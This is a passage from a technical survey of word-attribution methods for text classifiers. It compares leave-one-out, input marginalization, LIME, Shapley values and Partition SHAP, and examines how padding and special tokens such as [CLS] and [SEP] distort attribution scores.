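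This limit is weaker in log-odds, the scale that Kim and colleagues use. If the original probability were 0.999 and every other candidate reduced it to zero, "stepping" would still score about 4.5. But in the tests, the scores for "stepping" and "stone" stayed near zero, even after Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights three times.

They also compared input marginalization with simply cutting the word, which Kim and colleagues had not tried. These are the results on SST:

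| Test | Cutting the word | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve when the test deletes words (lower is better) | 0.4241 | 0.4732 |
| Area under the curve when BERT replaces them (lower is better) | 0.5065 | 0.4922 |
| Accuracy after retraining without the top 10% of words (lower is better) | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Overlap with human highlights (higher is better) | 0.276 | 0.238 |
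| Scores that change sign when the final layer is random (higher is better) | 71.4% | 62.3% |

In the first two rows, each method does better on the test that removes words the way it does, so the original result is little evidence of which is more faithful. The retraining result is statistically significant, but five similar comparisons, with more words removed or with BERT supplying replacements, showed no significant difference. Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The last row is the most worrying for input marginalization, because scores that describe a classifier should change when its weights do. The tests give good reason to doubt that input marginalization is better than deleting words, and weaker reason to think it is worse.

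Pham and colleagues also doubt that one missing word does much harm. Deleting a single token lowered accuracy on SST by 3.5 points, and replacing the token with BERT's guesses lowered accuracy by 2.2. However, accuracy changes only when the predicted class flips, so the comma example, where the probability falls by 0.089 and the class stays positive, would not affect it. Odd sentences could distort many attribution scores without changing accuracy much.

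### Which question each side answers

A similar dispute exists about how to leave features out when computing Shapley values. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways to fill in the missing features, either without regard to the known ones or with values that usually accompany them. They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose.

In their first example, a model predicts whether loan applicants will default. The predicted risk fell much more when they changed the features that ranked highest with correlations ignored than when they changed those that ranked highest with correlations respected, so the first ranking was "true to the model". In their second, they looked for the genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. Respecting the correlations recovered more of the right genes, because it spread credit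 to informative genes that the model did not use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise recommends setting a feature to a baseline for debugging, and conditioning on the data for measuring predictive importance.

Deleting a word is true to the model in this sense, while input marginalization is only partly so. Input marginalization gives a score of zero to any word the classifier ignores, since every candidate replacement produces the same output. But it also subtracts whatever the rest of the sentence already implies. After "a good stepping", the word "stone" tells a reader almost nothing new, so a score near zero is a reasonable measure of what the word added but a bad measure of whether the classifier uses it.

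A developer looking for shortcuts needs to know whether the classifier uses a word, so deleting the word is the better default. If a review ends in "7/10", a language model can probably guess the slash from the numbers around it. Input marginalization could then give the slash almost no credit, even if the classifier depends on the whole pattern.

The comma example is still a reason not to trust small scores from a single operation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only under identical replacements. In *ICE* (2026), another comparison of deletion with fluent replacement, the operation that made the attributions look better on SST-2 usually made them look worse on IMDB.

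### Redundant words

In "a moving, beautiful film", either "moving" or "beautiful" alone may be enough for a confident positive prediction. Leave-one-out then gives both words a score near zero, as it did with "dull" and "tedious".

Replacing a word can reveal an effect that deleting it doesn't. Harbecke and Alt scored the words of "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a classifier correctly rated as negative. Only the methods that used replacements gave "forced" a high score. Many of the replacements BERT suggested, such as "warm", "beautiful" and "sweet", turned the prediction positive. But the high score partly measures the praise in the new words, so it doesn't show what the classifier would do with no word there.

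*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured how redundancy affects models that answer questions about scanned documents. Each of its 81 main test inputs had six pages and contained the relevant fact at least twice. Between 40% and 55% of the correct answers stayed correct when a mask covered one copy of the fact but not when it covered every copy. A test that masks one place at a time would have missed the models' dependence on the fact in those cases. The figures don't show how common redundancy is, because the researchers chose inputs that had it.

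One solution is to remove several words together. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained a program to find the fewest words whose removal changes the prediction. In the film example, these would have to include both words of praise. LIME and Shapley values are based on removing many different subsets of the words.

Some researchers prefer to give repeated material less credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces RISE, a method that credits a piece of text only with what the remaining context can't supply. This helps identify passages that contribute something unique, but an auditor looking for everything the model relied on needs the repeated passages too.

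### Deleting the unimportant words

If low-scoring words don't matter, deleting them all should leave a sensible core. Feng, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) using input reduction, which deletes the lowest-scoring word, rescores the remaining words, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. To save time, they approximated leave-one-out with gradient times input, which they report selects the same words.

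The words left after input reduction were mostly nonsense. In one example, a question-answering model received a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened the question to "did", yet the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions shrank to 2.3 words. When people answered the reduced questions, their F1 score fell from 81 to 32, and they found them hardly more meaningful than questions with randomly deleted words.

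Deleting words also changed the scores of the words that remained. In one question, deleting a single supposedly unimportant word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. A heat-map doesn't predict the effect of removing several words, because it only describes the effect of removing each word on its own from the full text.

Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis on IMDB, but they took their main examples from other tasks because a one-word question is obviously unanswerable. A review cut down to "brilliant" still supports a positive label, so ending up with so few words is a bad sign only when they carry no sentiment.

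They blame overconfidence, because nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to assign low confidence to nonsense. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019), which uses input reduction to look for the causes of a BERT sentiment classifier's errors, notes that the method requires meaningful confidence values on unfamiliar inputs. Automatic essay graders have a similar weakness. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), two graders came within a point of their original mark when given only about half of an essay's words, added in order of attribution score.

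As a remedy, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be as uncertain as possible about the reduced texts. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the reduced questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words and made more sense to people. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect. Hase and colleagues instead train their classifier to give a damaged text its original label. Each approach suits some fragments: a classifier should probably still call "brilliant" positive, but there is no good reason for it to be confident about "did". Leave-one-out scores depend on how the classifier treats incomplete texts, which ordinary sentiment training does little to control.

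## LIME, Shapley values and words that act together

LIME and Shapley value methods delete many different sets of words rather than one word at a time. Both still give each word a single score, and for a word such as "bad" in "not bad", even the sign of that score depends on how the method combines the results of the deletions.

### LIME for text

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a classifier around one text with a linear model and uses the coefficients as word scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Like leave-one-out, it needs only the classifier's outputs. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure for a text with *d* distinct words:

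1. Pick a number *s* from 1 to *d* at random, then delete *s* randomly chosen words.
2. Run the classifier on what is left and record the probability of the class.
3. Give this shortened text a weight that is larger the fewer words are missing.
4. Repeat until there are 5,000 shortened texts.
5. Find the coefficients β for which β₀ + Σ βⱼ*z*ⱼ best matches the recorded probabilities, where *z*ⱼ is 1 if word *j* is present and 0 if it is missing. Errors on texts with a larger weight count for more.

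The score of word *j* is βⱼ. The weight in step 3 is

exp(−(1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*))² / 2ν²)

where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. (The software calls this 25, because it multiplies distances by 100.) A text that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine-tenths has 0.02.

Many of LIME's samples are therefore not close to the original text, despite the "local" in its name. For a 20-word review, only about 250 of the 5,000 samples are missing exactly one word, and the average sample is missing about half. ELI5, another library that follows LIME, shows a sample in its documentation (*black box text classifiers*) that begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". The objection that leave-one-out relies on damaged sentences applies more strongly to LIME.

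LIME can still reveal when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The highest-scoring words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

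### Settings that change the scores

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same review give somewhat different scores. Interpreto, another attribution library, uses 100 samples by default, while Captum's *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification* uses 32,000 for one short news item. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook LIME's sources of uncertainty.

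Captum's LIME tutorial keeps each word with a probability of ½ instead of first choosing at random how many words to delete. On a 20-word text, nearly all samples then lack between 5 and 15 words, and fewer than one in 32,000 lack exactly one. Both schemes are called LIME, but they sample different neighbourhoods of the text.

To leave a word out, Captum's tutorial deletes it instead of inserting a placeholder, because its classifier averages the embeddings of all the words and a placeholder would distort the average. For a transformer, the choice between deleting a word and replacing it with [MASK] matters for the same reasons as in leave-one-out.

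The version of LIME that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse deletes every copy of a word at once, so ten uses of "good" in a review share one score. This suits a classifier that only counts words, but it suits a transformer badly, since "good" and "not good" may occur in the same review. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME, turns this bag-of-words option off by default.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose LIME's kernel width. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

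### What is proved about the coefficients

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that with enough samples the coefficients settle close to fixed values, which depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. The number of samples their guarantee requires grows with the ninth power of *d* and with e^(10/ν²), which is e^160 at the default width. In practice LIME needs far fewer, and the scores from 100 runs with 5,000 samples each matched the predicted values well.

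They also worked out those values for simple classifiers. If the output is 1 when one particular word is present and 0 otherwise, that word scores 1 and the others score 0. If the output is 1 only when several words are present together, each of them gets a large positive score and the rest score close to zero. For a linear classifier that reads normalised word frequencies, a word's score is about 1.36 times its coefficient times its frequency value, assuming a very wide kernel. The factor is above 1 because deleting other words raises the relative frequency of those that remain. If a classifier is the sum of two smaller ones, its LIME scores are the sums of theirs, which helps with random forests.

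These checks are reassuring, but they cover classifiers that a person could mostly understand without LIME. The proofs don't show how LIME behaves on a transformer, where the effect of a word depends heavily on its neighbours. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a model may be too non-linear, even for small changes to the text, for any linear explanation to be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing the user the result.

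### "Not bad" in full

Suppose a classifier gives these log-odds for the positive class:

| Words present | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

Leave-one-out starts from the full phrase. Removing "not" lowers the log-odds from 1 to −2, so "not" scores +3. Removing "bad" lowers them from 1 to −0.5, so "bad" scores +1.5. The scores add up to 4.5, although the phrase raised the log-odds by only 1.

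The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the words. The method adds the words to an empty text one at a time, records how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a master's thesis, writes it in this form:

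φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ_π [*f*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*P*)]

where π runs over the *n*! orders and *P* is the set of words that come before word *i* in that order. With two words there are two orders:

| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 | 1 − (−0.5) = +1.5 |
| "bad", then "not" | 1 − (−2) = +3 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | +1.25 | −0.25 |

The Shapley values sum to 1, the difference between the full text's score and the empty text's. The changes add up to that difference in every order, so their averages do too.

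In "not bad", the word "bad" scores +1.5 with leave-one-out and −0.25 with the Shapley value, and both are calculated correctly. "Not" turns "bad" into praise, so deleting "bad" makes the text less positive. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding "bad" before "not" and after it, and that average is slightly negative.

The gap between the methods comes from the interaction between the two words, which is the output for both minus what their separate effects would predict:

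*f*(both) − *f*("not") − *f*("bad") + *f*(neither) = 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 3.5

If the two words' separate effects simply added up, the log-odds would be −2.5. With both words present, the log-odds are actually +1, which is 3.5 higher. The Shapley value adds half of this difference to each word's separate effect, while leave-one-out adds all of it to both words and so counts it twice.

| Score | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
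|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the word on its own | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Shapley value (plus half the interaction) | +1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out (plus all the interaction) | +3 | +1.5 | 4.5 |

The word scores alone don't reveal that an interaction exists. A different classifier might treat "not" as a mildly positive word worth 1.25 and "bad" as worth −0.25, and simply add them. It would have exactly the same Shapley values for this phrase, although it knows nothing about negation. The interaction term is 3.5 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. (An interaction can also be negative. For "dull" and "tedious", where either word is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.)

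The example also shows that a LIME score can change sign with the kernel width. If a linear model fits the four texts with equal weights, the coefficients are +1.25 and −0.25, the same as the Shapley values, but the fit is poor and misses each output by 0.875. A narrow kernel gives the empty text almost no weight, and the coefficients then approach +3 and +1.5. Something similar may have happened to "came".

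### Two to the power *n*

A word's contribution depends on which other words are present, so computing an exact Shapley value requires the classifier's output for every subset of the text's words. A text of *n* words has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 words and a billion for 30. One way to avoid computing them all is to estimate the value by averaging the word's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which the words can be added.

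Another is Kernel SHAP, from the software library SHAP, which fits a linear model to a sample of subsets much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. A subset with *s* of the *n* words has the weight

(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) · *s* · (*n* − *s*)]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. The fit must match the empty and the full text exactly. With these weights, and all the subsets, the coefficients are the Shapley values. A text with a single word left counts as much as one with a single word missing, whereas LIME nearly ignores the former.

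shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, from a library for Shapley values and interactions, applies Kernel SHAP to "I really loved this amazing film". The classifier is a DistilBERT trained on IMDB, and [MASK] replaces absent words. With 50 queries, "amazing" scores 0.156, "loved" 0.147 and "really" 0.137, while the other three words score between −0.02 and 0.05. "Really" expresses no opinion of its own, so much of its score could be its share of an interaction with "loved", but the single number can't confirm that.

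Choosing the empty text takes as much care here as choosing the baseline for integrated gradients. The film sentence scores 0.472 above six [MASK] tokens, and "This movie was terrible and boring", also six words, scores 1.521 below them. The supposedly empty text therefore scores about three times closer to the positive sentence than to the negative one.

### Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP reduces the number of queries by arranging the words in a tree. It first divides the text into two groups and treats each group as a single player, which takes four queries: one with neither group present, one with each group alone, and one with both. It then divides each group's credit between its two halves, once with the other group present and once with it absent, and repeats this until it reaches single words.

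According to SHAP's documentation, the running time grows with the square of the number of words if the tree is balanced, while the running time of the exact calculation grows exponentially. For 16 words, the full tree-based procedure takes 172 queries, compared with 65,536 for the exact calculation.

Ignoring most orders reduces the computation. With four words in two pairs, only 8 of the 24 possible orders keep each pair together. SHAP's *Exact explainer* calls the resulting scores Owen values, after an extension of the Shapley value to players in groups. Fulop points out that Owen values allow only one level of groups, and that the correct name for scores based on groups within groups is Winter values. *Simple California Demo 2.0*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, now uses that name too.

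The tree also changes the scores. Fulop gives a small example in which two features can substitute for each other, which also applies to a phrase such as "never dull or boring". Suppose the evidence for "positive" is 1 if "never" occurs with at least one of "dull" and "boring", and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are ⅔ for "never" and ⅙ for each of the others. If "dull" and "boring" form a group, "never" gets ½ and the other two get ¼ each. For a linear model, the grouping makes no difference. Fulop found in his experiments that Winter values approximate Shapley values closely. In a text with negation, however, a tree that separates "not" from "bad" could matter.

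On long reviews, the method often stops before it reaches single words. SHAP's *text plot* explains a DistilBERT sentiment model's predictions on IMDB reviews. In one review, "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either." gets a single score of +0.977 for 13 tokens, so the reader can't see what either "not" contributed. In another, a block of 157 tokens shares a score of −0.086. The software groups tokens this way because users often want to run the model fewer times than the text has tokens. It also deliberately merges small groups of tokens that interact strongly, which is a sensible way to display a phrase like "not bad".

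In the same review, the log-odds for "positive" are −2.17 with all the words hidden, a probability of about 0.10. The full review has log-odds of 3.63, so the scores have to add up to the difference, 5.80. Of that total, 2.17 only offsets the negative log-odds of the hidden text. "But" has the highest score in the review, +2.49.

### Why a transformer does not add

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that additive scores suit transformers badly even when the text contains no negation. An additive model gives each token a fixed weight, and the log-odds are the sum of the weights plus a constant. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, one copy adds 1.5 to the log-odds and three copies add 4.5.

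Attention weights add up to 1, so attention computes an average rather than a sum. If every token in the text is "perfect", the model averages identical vectors and gets the same vector back. This happens at every layer, so the output is the same for one copy of the word as for three. A transformer therefore can't reproduce an additive model, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

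The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which real models use to represent each token's position. With them, a model could in principle distinguish one copy from three, but Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to undo the averaging for every possible text. To test this, they trained models on artificial texts with a ten-word vocabulary and labels that followed an additive rule. An ordinary fully connected network learned the rule fairly well. The transformers, which had positional embeddings, gave almost the same output however often "perfect" was repeated. Shapley values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high for short runs of the word and too low for long ones, although the correct value was always 1.5.

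The proof rules out a fixed list of weights that works for every text. LIME and Shapley values describe only one review at a time, so they can give "perfect" a different score in the next one. The proof doesn't establish how large the error is within one review, so that has to be measured in experiments.

As a replacement, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token a value *v* and an importance *s*:

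log-odds = Σ αᵢ*v*(*t*ᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(*s*(*t*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*t*ⱼ))

SLALOM gives each token a value, which is the output for that token on its own, and an importance, which determines how much the token counts among others. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but such a low importance that other words easily outweighed it. The importance and value correspond to the attention weight and polarity that are multiplied together in the older LSTM classifiers, except that SLALOM fits both numbers to the model's outputs.

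To measure the error within a text, one test of SLALOM removed up to ten random tokens and used each method's scores to predict the change in output. The version of SLALOM designed for this purpose had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, LRP. The comparison probably favors SLALOM, because this version is also fitted to texts with a few tokens removed. Fitting an additive model to the same texts would show how much of the gain comes from SLALOM's second score.

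SLALOM's second score does little to improve the ranking of words. When Leemann and colleagues rebuilt IMDB reviews by inserting the highest-scoring tokens first, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032 on a measure where lower is better, and LRP averaged 0.041. LIME did about as well as SLALOM on BERT (0.024 compared with 0.023) but much worse on GPT-2. SLALOM took 2 to 4 seconds per text, SHAP took 11.6 seconds, and LRP took 0.02 seconds.

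SLALOM can't describe "not bad" either. Its output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so if the two tokens have values of −0.5 and −2, the output lies between those numbers and can't reach +1. SLALOM corrects for the way attention dilutes a word in a long text, which is a separate problem from negation. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

### Scores for pairs and phrases

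The direct solution is to report the interactions. In a longer text, the interaction between "not" and "bad" depends on which other words are present, so a library such as shapiq averages it over different subsets of those words. Its example shows the result as a network, with words as points and interactions as lines. This is readable for six words, but a 20-token sentence has 190 pairs and a 179-token review has 15,931. Pairwise interactions also miss effects that need three words, as in "not very good".

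Scoring whole phrases avoids the long list of pairs. The simplest method removes the entire phrase at once, which gives "not bad" a score of +1 in the example. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced for LSTMs in 2018, scores a phrase without removing it. It splits each of the network's internal vectors into a part that comes from the phrase and a part that comes from everything else, and tracks both parts through to the output. The phrase can then have a positive score even if "bad" has a negative one.

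Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2019) automated the choice of phrases to score by starting from single words and repeatedly merging neighbouring groups, which produces a tree with a score at every branch. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) instead start with the full text and split it where the interaction between neighbouring parts is weakest. Their tree depends on the model rather than being fixed in advance, so it has a better chance of keeping "not" and "bad" together.

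### Scores for sentences

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) recommend whole sentences as the unit for longer texts. A sentence's score can be the sum of its token scores, or SHAP can calculate it by removing whole sentences at a time. The second method requires much less computation, since a review with ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets. It also damages the text less, because every remaining sentence is intact.

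One study tested whether sentence scores are more stable than token scores, using IMDB and two other collections. It trained the same model twice from different random starting weights and compared the top quarter of each model's ranking. The overlap was greater for sentences than for tokens. SHAP's sentence scores also varied less from run to run.

They then compared a trained model with one whose weights outside the encoder were random. A good method should give different rankings for the two models, and for BERT on IMDB the top sentences had no overlap in almost half the cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a review with eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two unrelated rankings would share neither of them 54% of the time. With 200 tokens, two unrelated top quarters of 50 tokens would almost always share some. Part of the difference between sentences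 and tokens therefore comes from the size of the units. The comparison of two trained models is better evidence, because unit size affects the expected overlap much less there.

Sentence scores are more stable than word scores, but they can't separate the effect of "moving" from that of "7/10" when both are in the same sentence. A developer looking for shortcuts therefore still needs word scores for the sentences that rank highest.

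*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group the words themselves in an interactive tool and then see how the prediction changes as groups are deleted or inserted. Participants in the study found these explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods, Partition SHAP and MExGen. This is evidence of plausibility, but people may well prefer explanations based on their own groups simply because they chose them.

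## Padding and special tokens

Transformers and convolutional networks also receive tokens that aren't in the original text, such as padding that brings the text to a required length and markers like [CLS] and [SEP]. Attribution methods score these tokens along with the words, and padding can change the scores of the words around it.

### Why texts need filler

Software stores a batch of texts as a rectangular block of numbers, so all the texts in it must have the same length. This is why "I hate this so much!" needed eight padding tokens when it shared a batch with a longer sentence. A convolutional network can need padding even for a single text. A filter that covers *w* tokens produces *n* − *w* + 1 outputs on a text of *n* tokens, so a filter five tokens wide can't run on a three-word review.

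Some classifiers require all inputs to be the same length. *Bidirectional Recurrent Models for Offensive Tweet Classification* (2019) describes LSTMs that took exactly 50 words per tweet, and leaves open whether the amount of padding in short tweets mattered.

A transformer can ignore filler with the help of an attention mask, the list of ones and zeros that marks which positions hold real text. In an attention layer, the mask sets the raw score of every filler position to minus infinity (or a very large negative number), so the softmax gives it a weight of zero. Without a mask, the attention formula in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) rearranges to

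*y*′ = (1 − *r*) · *y* + *r* · *v*

where *y* is the layer's output without filler, *r* is the filler's share of the attention, and *v* is the filler's own average vector. Each real token's contribution shrinks by the factor 1 − *r*. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) shows that the size of the disturbance depends on the number of padding tokens and on how far their raw scores fall below those of the informative tokens. If four words each have a raw score of 2 and every padding token has 0, four padding tokens take 12% of the attention and 124 take 81%.

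### "Best film ever" in seven tokens

In attribution, [PAD] also stands in for missing words in the baseline. Captum's tutorial on IMDB reviews uses it for both purposes. The classifier, the convolutional network described earlier, has no mask. The code adds [PAD] to any text shorter than seven tokens, builds a baseline of seven [PAD] tokens, and runs integrated gradients with 500 steps. "Best film ever" becomes three words and four padding tokens, and the model gives it a probability of 0.87 of being positive.

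The four padding tokens score exactly zero because the input and the baseline both contain [PAD] at these positions. They would score zero even if the padding strongly affected the model's output.

The filler can affect the prediction because the network keeps each filter's highest output over all the windows in the text. Leaving aside windows that mix words and filler, suppose a filter three tokens wide outputs 0.8 on "best film ever" and 0.3 on pure filler. The filter already outputs 0.3 on the baseline, which is all filler, so the words receive credit for a rise of 0.5 rather than 0.8. If the filter had output only 0.1 on the words, the maximum would have come from the filler, and the words would have received no credit from that filter. The scores don't divide up the baseline's output, which includes the filler's influence.

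*HCDIR* (2023), which describes a system for detecting hateful comments, uses a baseline of padding tokens and takes a zero score to mean that a feature had no significant influence. That interpretation fails for padding in the input, which scores zero because the baseline is also padding.

After computing the scores, the tutorial divides them by their L2 norm. For example, raw scores of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4 sum to 1.9 and have a norm of 1.3, so the displayed scores would be 0.92, 0.23 and 0.31, which sum to 1.46. The tutorial's column for the total attribution score shows the sum after rescaling, which no longer equals the change in the output. Rescaling preserves the ratios between words in one review but makes scores from different reviews incomparable.

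The tutorial's baseline always has seven tokens, even when the text is longer. All six example sentences fit, but a user would have to change the code before scoring a full review.

### Zeros from a mask and zeros from a baseline

Filler gets different scores under different methods:

| Method | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Usually not 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 if the [PAD] embedding is all zeros, otherwise usually not | 0 |
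| Integrated gradients, [PAD] baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] at every position of the baseline | Usually not 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing with [PAD] | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing with [MASK] | Usually not 0 | 0 |

With a mask, a score of zero reflects the fact that padding cannot affect the output. Without one, the two [PAD] methods still give padding a score of zero, even if it affects the output, because they compare the token with itself. A heat-map looks the same in both cases. A plain gradient can reveal the effect of unmasked padding, but not reliably. In a network that keeps only the highest output, for example, padding outside the selected windows has a gradient of zero.

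The right-hand column assumes that the mask covers every step, including the last, where many models combine the token vectors into one. *MaBERT* (2026) gives padding a weight of zero at that step, and Mohebbi and colleagues leave padding out of their average. *No Training Required* (2019) reports that when the software included padded positions in taking the maximum, accuracy depended on whether it had sorted the sentences by length before batching them. The GenSen encoder's accuracy on SST-2 was 83.2% with sorting and 83.9% without. On another task, it was 94.1% with sorting and 92.4% without.

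### Filler changes the scores of words

Suppose a model averages the token values over all positions and uses the result as its log-odds. It has no mask, and [PAD] has a value of 0. In a four-token text, one word has a value of 4 and the other three tokens have a value of 0.

| Length | Log-odds | Probability | Score of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 4/4 = 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 8 tokens, 4 of them [PAD] | 4/8 = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

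Leave-one-out with [PAD] and integrated gradients with a [PAD] baseline both give these scores. In the second row, the filler scores zero but halves the word's score. An average gives every position equal weight, so *r* in the attention formula is one-half.

All the words' scores shrink by the same factor here, so their ranking stays the same. If the software divides the scores by their norm, as Captum's tutorial does, the two heat-maps are identical. If a non-linear layer follows the average, the ranking can also change.

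In a network that uses max pooling, extra padding stops affecting the scores once there is enough of it to fill a filter's whole window. Every further window of padding produces the same output, so the maximum doesn't change.

### [PAD] in the baseline of a transformer

A transformer's attention mask hides the [PAD] tokens that fill out a short input, but not necessarily the [PAD] tokens in an attribution baseline. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for the attribution library Alibi, explains the predictions of a DistilBERT sentiment model. The tutorial pads even "I love you, I like you" to 256 tokens. Its baseline replaces the words with [PAD] and keeps the special tokens. The code passes the original sentence's attention mask along with this baseline, so the model appears to attend to the [PAD] tokens that replace words and ignore those at the end.

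Models are normally trained with padding masked, so an unmasked [PAD] token is an input they weren't trained on. This is consistent with Madsen and colleagues' objection to padding baselines.

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested how ten chat models react to visible padding. They put up to 128 padding tokens in front of prompts and set the mask to treat them as real text. Four or more padding tokens sharply reduced answer quality in both Llama 2 models and the smallest first-generation Qwen model, while the Gemma models still performed well. The experiment measured generated text and internal activations, not attribution scores, but it suggests that [PAD] is a more neutral replacement token in some models than in others.

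*Padding Tone* (2025) examines six text-to-image systems that don't mask padding. In some of them, the padding positions carry information about the prompt that affects the image.

### Left and right padding

A transformer also needs each token's position. BERT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position (0, 1, 2 and so on) to the token's embedding. If the padding comes after the text, the real tokens keep their positions. If it comes first and the software counts it when numbering positions, a four-token text occupies positions 4 to 7 when padded to length 8, and 124 to 127 when padded to length 128. The model then receives different vectors for the same words, even if the mask hides all the padding.

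In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) measured how padding affects predictions. They trained 180 classifiers from scratch on five datasets, including SST-2 and IMDB, and compared each model's predictions on the same texts at different padded lengths. They also tested two pretrained models with rotary positions, a scheme that depends only on the distance between tokens.

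| Padding side | Learned position vectors | Rotary positions |
|---|---|---|
| Left | GPT-2: 20.1% of labels changed | Qwen3: none |
| Right | BERT: none | ModernBERT: none |

Left padding therefore causes problems only when position vectors depend on the column. Even when the GPT-2 models' predicted label stayed the same, the predicted probabilities shifted by an average of 7 points in the small models and 14 in the large ones.

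The remedy is to number only the real tokens, starting from zero. When Kasa and colleagues trained GPT-2 models this way, none of 25,986 predictions changed with the padded length. Restoring the column numbers changed 5,769 of those predictions. The numbering has to be the same in training and in use. Switching a model trained with column numbers to numbering only real tokens lowered its accuracy by up to 9.88 points.

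These measurements are of outputs, but under completeness the sum of the attribution scores depends on those outputs. If the output on a sentence changes with the padded length, the sum must also change, unless the output on the baseline changes by the same amount.

In models like GPT-2, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Padding after the text therefore can't affect the words, but it occupies the last position, where a classifier built on such a model often takes its final vector, so the code must find the last real token. Padding before the text avoids this problem, which is one reason people pad inputs to generative models on the left, but the words can attend to that padding if the mask is missing. Himelstein and colleagues report that leaving out the mask is a recurring mistake among users of Hugging Face's software.

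Some generative models reuse the end-of-text token as [PAD]. A padding baseline for such a model is therefore a sequence of end-of-text tokens, which the model has learned to treat as the end of a document, not as missing words. Code that masks every token with the padding index will also mask a genuine end-of-text token, possibly the one whose position the classifier uses for its prediction.

Display code can also depend on the padding side. Seldon's tutorial cuts off the heat-map at the first [PAD]. This works for DistilBERT, where the padding comes at the end, but with left padding it would remove the whole review.

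### [CLS], [SEP] and [UNK]

In a BERT-style classifier, the head reads the final vector at [CLS], so every word's influence has to pass through that position. *GlobEnc* (2022) therefore scores each token by its contribution to that vector. The input embedding of [CLS], however, is the same in every review, so it can't explain why one review is positive and another negative.

Seldon keeps [CLS] and [SEP] in the baseline, as Aghababaei and colleagues do, so the markers score zero and the whole change in the output is attributed to the words. This is usually the best choice, because the classifier never receives a text without these markers. The word scores then measure how much the words add to an otherwise empty text in the usual format.

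The alternative is to replace the special tokens in the baseline as well, which gives them scores too. Suppose the output rises by 3.0 from baseline to input, of which the words get 2.1, [CLS] gets 0.7 and [SEP] gets 0.2. If the software leaves the special tokens out of the heat-map, the visible scores sum to 2.1, so completeness no longer holds, and readers can't see that 0.9 is missing. Anyone who drops these scores should at least report their sum. Sharing the 0.9 among the words would restore the total, but the division would be arbitrary.

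Attention scores have a similar gap. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) uses the attention weights from [CLS] to the other tokens but leaves out those on special tokens. The words stay in the same order of importance, but the remaining weights no longer add up to 1.

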